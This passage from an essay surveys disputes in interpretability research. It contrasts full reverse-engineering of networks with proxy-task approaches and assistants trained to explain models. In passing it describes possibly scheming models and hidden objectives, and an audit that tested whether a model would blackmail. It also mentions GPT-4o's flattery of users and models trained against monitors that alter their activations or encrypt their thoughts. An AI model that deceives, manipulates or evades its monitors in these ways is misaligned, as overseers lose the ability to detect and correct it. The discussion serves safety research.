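Gao compares partial methods to debugging software with print statements, where a programmer adds commands that display a few values while the program runs. Each run shows a little, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the running program directly, may reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao expects a full understanding of a network to help most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming.

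Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current systems, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. If they know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. Someone who fixes software by switching settings until the fault disappears can't predict what will break the fix. This is a good argument for learning why a method works, but it doesn't show that doing so requires understanding the whole network.

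Gao also disputes the idea that this work lacks feedback. "Full understanding" has no precise definition, but two standards can measure progress towards it:

1. **Features.** Researchers explain when each feature activates, then replace the real activations with ones simulated from the explanations. The model should perform as well as before.
2. **Circuits.** Researchers apply causal scrubbing, or a better successor, to their account of a behaviour. Again, the model should perform as well as before.

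In December 2025, Gao wrote that every existing technique scored exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers could think of. For Gao, this means there is plenty of progress left to measure. But a test that everything fails can't show which method is better, so researchers use weaker tests and make them stricter over time. Gao thinks this creates an incentive problem, because a paper that uses a stricter test will seem less impressive. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

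Newer circuits show some progress. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. OpenAI's models, whose weights are mostly zero, perform behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The newer circuits also pass a somewhat harder test, because OpenAI's researchers used averages over all kinds of training text for the mean ablation. Unlike Wang and colleagues' averages, these contain no information that a name comes next.

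The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI trained these models to have simple circuits. Gao acknowledges this, and adds that neurons picked at random from the models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao hopes researchers can build a fully interpretable counterpart of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and then use what they learn to do the same for GPT-2.

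Tigges and colleagues later ran a test with simulated neuron activations on an ordinary language model, and it comes close to Gao's first standard. The result was well above zero, but it doesn't show that the descriptions could replace all of a model's neurons at once.

### Training an assistant to do the understanding

Steinhardt thinks both sides are partly right. Gao's approach accounts for how a network builds complicated computations out of simpler ones, but it is indirect and may be impossible. Google DeepMind's approach stays close to observable behaviour but accounts too little for that structure. Steinhardt proposes instead to train an AI assistant on a task it can do well only by learning how another model works.

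The main example is a Predictive Concept Decoder, which researchers train as follows:

1. An encoder receives the model's activations and reduces them to a short list of active concepts.
2. A decoder sees only this list and predicts what the model will write next. Both parts practise on a large amount of web text.
3. The researchers then train the system to answer people's questions about the model.

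For the newsgroup network, the encoder might pass on "message header" and "mentions God". The decoder could then correctly predict the network's answer, "atheist", for a believer's post that contains "Posting". If the encoder passed on only "mentions God", the decoder would probably predict the wrong answer, and training would push the encoder to include the header too. People can read the same list and see what the network's answer depends on.

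The decoder's predictions are easy to check, and more data and computing power should improve them. An assistant could also keep track of far more detail than a person. But the encoder and decoder might come to use a concept in a way that doesn't match its label, so people could misunderstand the list even when the predictions are accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a similar risk with their natural language autoencoders, and tested for it by paraphrasing the descriptions. Steinhardt suggests rewarding the assistant for how well people do with its answers, using a language model in place of the people.

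*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a larger version that Transluce plans to build. It would learn from a huge collection of experiments on one model, practise on tasks with verified answers, and finally learn to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the model has an objective it would deny if asked directly. The assistant should turn the question into something testable, produce examples, and do both in a way people have good reason to trust.

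An assistant like this could be good at finding problems nobody specified, because people could ask it broad questions and it could run many experiments. Trust is harder to establish, because researchers can check its claims about what a model will output, but can usually check its claims about hidden objectives only if somebody planted the objective. The assistant's record would then have the same weakness as any other record based on planted flaws.

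### Whether researchers and models game the proxies

When people optimise a measure, they often improve the score without improving what it was supposed to track. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector would score 95% on a benchmark of 100 lies if the model admitted to 95 of them in its reasoning, but only 5% if a more careful model admitted to 5.

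In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, several steering directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it blackmail anyone. Researchers who looked only at the model's remarks would have rated these directions as highly as the ones that changed its behaviour. Choosing the directions that produced the most blackmail would also have been a mistake, because some might have caused misconduct directly, and the researchers wanted to find out how the model behaved when it did not suspect a test.

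The team's answer is to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the real goal, test the method on different data, and replace the proxy when it stops being informative. This is sensible, and researchers who aim for full understanding need to do it too, since Gao expects them to find flaws in the stricter measures as well. But the approach depends on someone thinking of the right way to test for a gap between the proxy and the goal, so it is least reliable for problems that nobody has imagined.

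It also mainly addresses researchers who choose methods that happen to suit a benchmark. A different problem arises when a model is trained against a tool, because the model can change its own behaviour or activations. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that this limits the usefulness of any approach that finds a warning signal and then optimises against it. Developers can slow the problem by using the signal only to choose between models or training methods, which puts less pressure on the model than training against the signal directly. Another commenter warns that a model might in the worst case encrypt its thoughts so that a monitor could not read them.

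The first commenter thinks full understanding may remain useful for longer under such pressure, because developers could find the cause of a problem and correct it there. This is plausible but untested, and a network whose training has obscured its reasoning might also be harder to reverse-engineer. Researchers could test this by training small models against several tools and measuring how quickly each tool stops working. That would be more informative than comparing the tools only on models that weren't trained against them.

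### Whether breakthroughs can be planned

In a comment on Google DeepMind's proposal, Richard Ngo objected that important scientific discoveries rarely start from a plan for having an impact. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had invented the theories. Researchers who consider only work they expect to have an impact within ten years may therefore avoid the most important questions.

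Rohin Shah, whom the team credits with seeing many of its points well before it did, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Shah and Ngo also disagreed about what kind of progress would be enough. Ngo prefers scientific approaches partly because researchers would know in advance that a solution works. Shah thinks engineering approaches such as monitoring could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not be sure beforehand that they would. This matters for the requirement to limit what a test could have missed, because a monitor might well prevent every disaster without giving anyone grounds for confidence that it will.

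The team concedes that undirected research might produce the largest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they suspect that too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it. They suggest that researchers explore for about two weeks, then check whether the resulting insight leads to a successful prediction. Researchers would then decide whether to continue, and the team accepts that some areas need longer.

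In one such project, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason step by step with the ordinary model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders something. The ordinary model was decent at continuing from "Wait" but did not write it at the right points. So they generated the text with the ordinary model and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They had not planned this test at the start, but it let them check their finding.

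Lindsey's colleagues needed more time for a project on what makes a chatbot behave like an assistant. They worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the assistant's character. This gave them their first practical question, which was whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's team believes the project would have been less likely to succeed if it had begun with a proxy task. The team attributes this kind of success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where more is left to discover.

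Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends basic research by listing fields once considered irrelevant, such as number theory, which became essential to encryption, and neural networks, which came to dominate AI. The list would be stronger if it also included dismissed fields that never became useful. Potts has better evidence in cases where analysis led to better models. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an improved image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer.

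These improvements made models more capable, but not necessarily safer. Potts admitted in August 2025, before the Sonnet 4.5 audit, that there was still no safety success to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no circuit or other finding about the model's internals played a part.

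### Whether anyone can fully understand a large model

A commenter on Gao's essay argued that full understanding is out of reach if it means that one person can answer any question about a model, because the model has absorbed too much detail from the world. If the person may take as long as they like over each question, they would still have to rule out anything elsewhere in the network that could change the answer. For example, finding the units that detect "Posting" would not establish that the newsgroup network ignores authors' names. The person would also have to check that no other combination of units responds to names.

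The third meaning requires only a well-supported answer, without anything like a proof. The commenter thought even this was hard in practice because of backup components, such as the attention heads that take over when others stop working. If researchers lower their aim this far, it becomes unclear how their approach differs from Google DeepMind's. The commenter still wanted the work to continue, because it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

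Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but defends pursuing it as a large bet with a large payoff. Potts is more optimistic, arguing that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Biologists, Potts notes, haven't given up on understanding living things. Researchers can observe and change every activation in a network, which helps with experiments. But people design the training process, and the mechanisms emerge from it, so having built a network doesn't tell them how it works.

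Cammarata reports newer evidence that some networks are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. In InceptionV1, the image classifier from the early work on circuits, almost none of the last layer's neurons seemed easy to interpret. After standard improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret. If this holds more widely, the hard-to-interpret neurons that looked like a fundamental obstacle were partly due to a flaw in one design. Researchers would still have to explain how huge numbers of interpretable neurons work together.

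A more radical objection is that the explanations may describe things that aren't there. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue that interpretability rests on reification, the mistake of treating abstractions and statistical patterns as concrete things. They criticise the search for hidden causes inside networks, which Pope Leo XIV had just endorsed in an encyclical on AI. The convincing explanations of random networks showed that the risk of reification is real. But an intervention can show that a direction affects a model's behaviour even if "deception" is a poor name for it, so the objection is a better reason to distrust labels than to give up on experiments.

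A partial understanding may also be enough. A Google DeepMind team believes that networks contain some clear structure that explains the main factors in their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also help performance. It believes interpretability's successes have come from the clear structure, and is willing to ignore the messy rules or limit their influence. This may work well for debugging a known problem, but researchers would need some reason to believe that the messy rules can't produce a rare danger before ruling it out.

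### Disagreements about facts and about effort

Some of these disputes are about facts, and further research could narrow them. The table combines Gao's views with those of commenters who support full understanding, and its last column lists evidence that might help.

| Question | Supporters of useful tasks | Supporters of full understanding | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the first dangerous systems resemble today's models? | Fairly closely, if they arrive soon | Probably not | Whether methods developed on one generation of models keep working on the next |
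| Is the clear part of a network enough to explain dangerous behaviour? | It has been enough for useful work so far | Researchers may be missing something important | Whether flaws discovered in other ways were visible to the tools beforehand |
| Which tools keep working when developers train against them? | Simple tools may fail, so researchers must keep testing them | A deeper understanding may last longer | Experiments that train the same model against different tools |
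| Can full understanding arrive in time? | Progress has been disappointing | Perhaps, with ten years of work or a lot of help from AI | Results on strict tests as models get larger |

The first question also divides people who favour useful tasks. A commenter on Google DeepMind's proposal argued that problems researchers construct can be better stand-ins for future problems than those that occur naturally today. For example, prefilling the opening words of a model's answer can reveal its secrets today, but a more capable model might detect the prefilling. Researchers could train a current model to recognise prefilling and test whether the method still works. One of the team's researchers agreed that this could answer a narrow question, but doubted that open-ended exploration of such a model would reveal anything general. The two largely agreed by the end of the exchange.

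Much of the remaining disagreement is about what researchers should work on next. Google DeepMind's team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and wants it to continue. Gao values practical feedback, and the commenter who doubted that full understanding was possible suspected that the two sides might not differ much about what to do. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging whether a model is safe, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing of behaviour in the near term. Potts would also invest seriously in interpretability over the long term, to support those tests and prepare for the time when they fail.

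How to divide effort depends on what the rest of the field is doing. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team argued for moving people towards useful tasks because it thought most of the field favoured curiosity-driven research, although it found it hard to tell whether full reverse-engineering itself was overcrowded. A year later, Anthropic's team has made a similar move. If other teams follow, someone who agreed with Google DeepMind could, by the same reasoning, favour putting the next researcher on full understanding.
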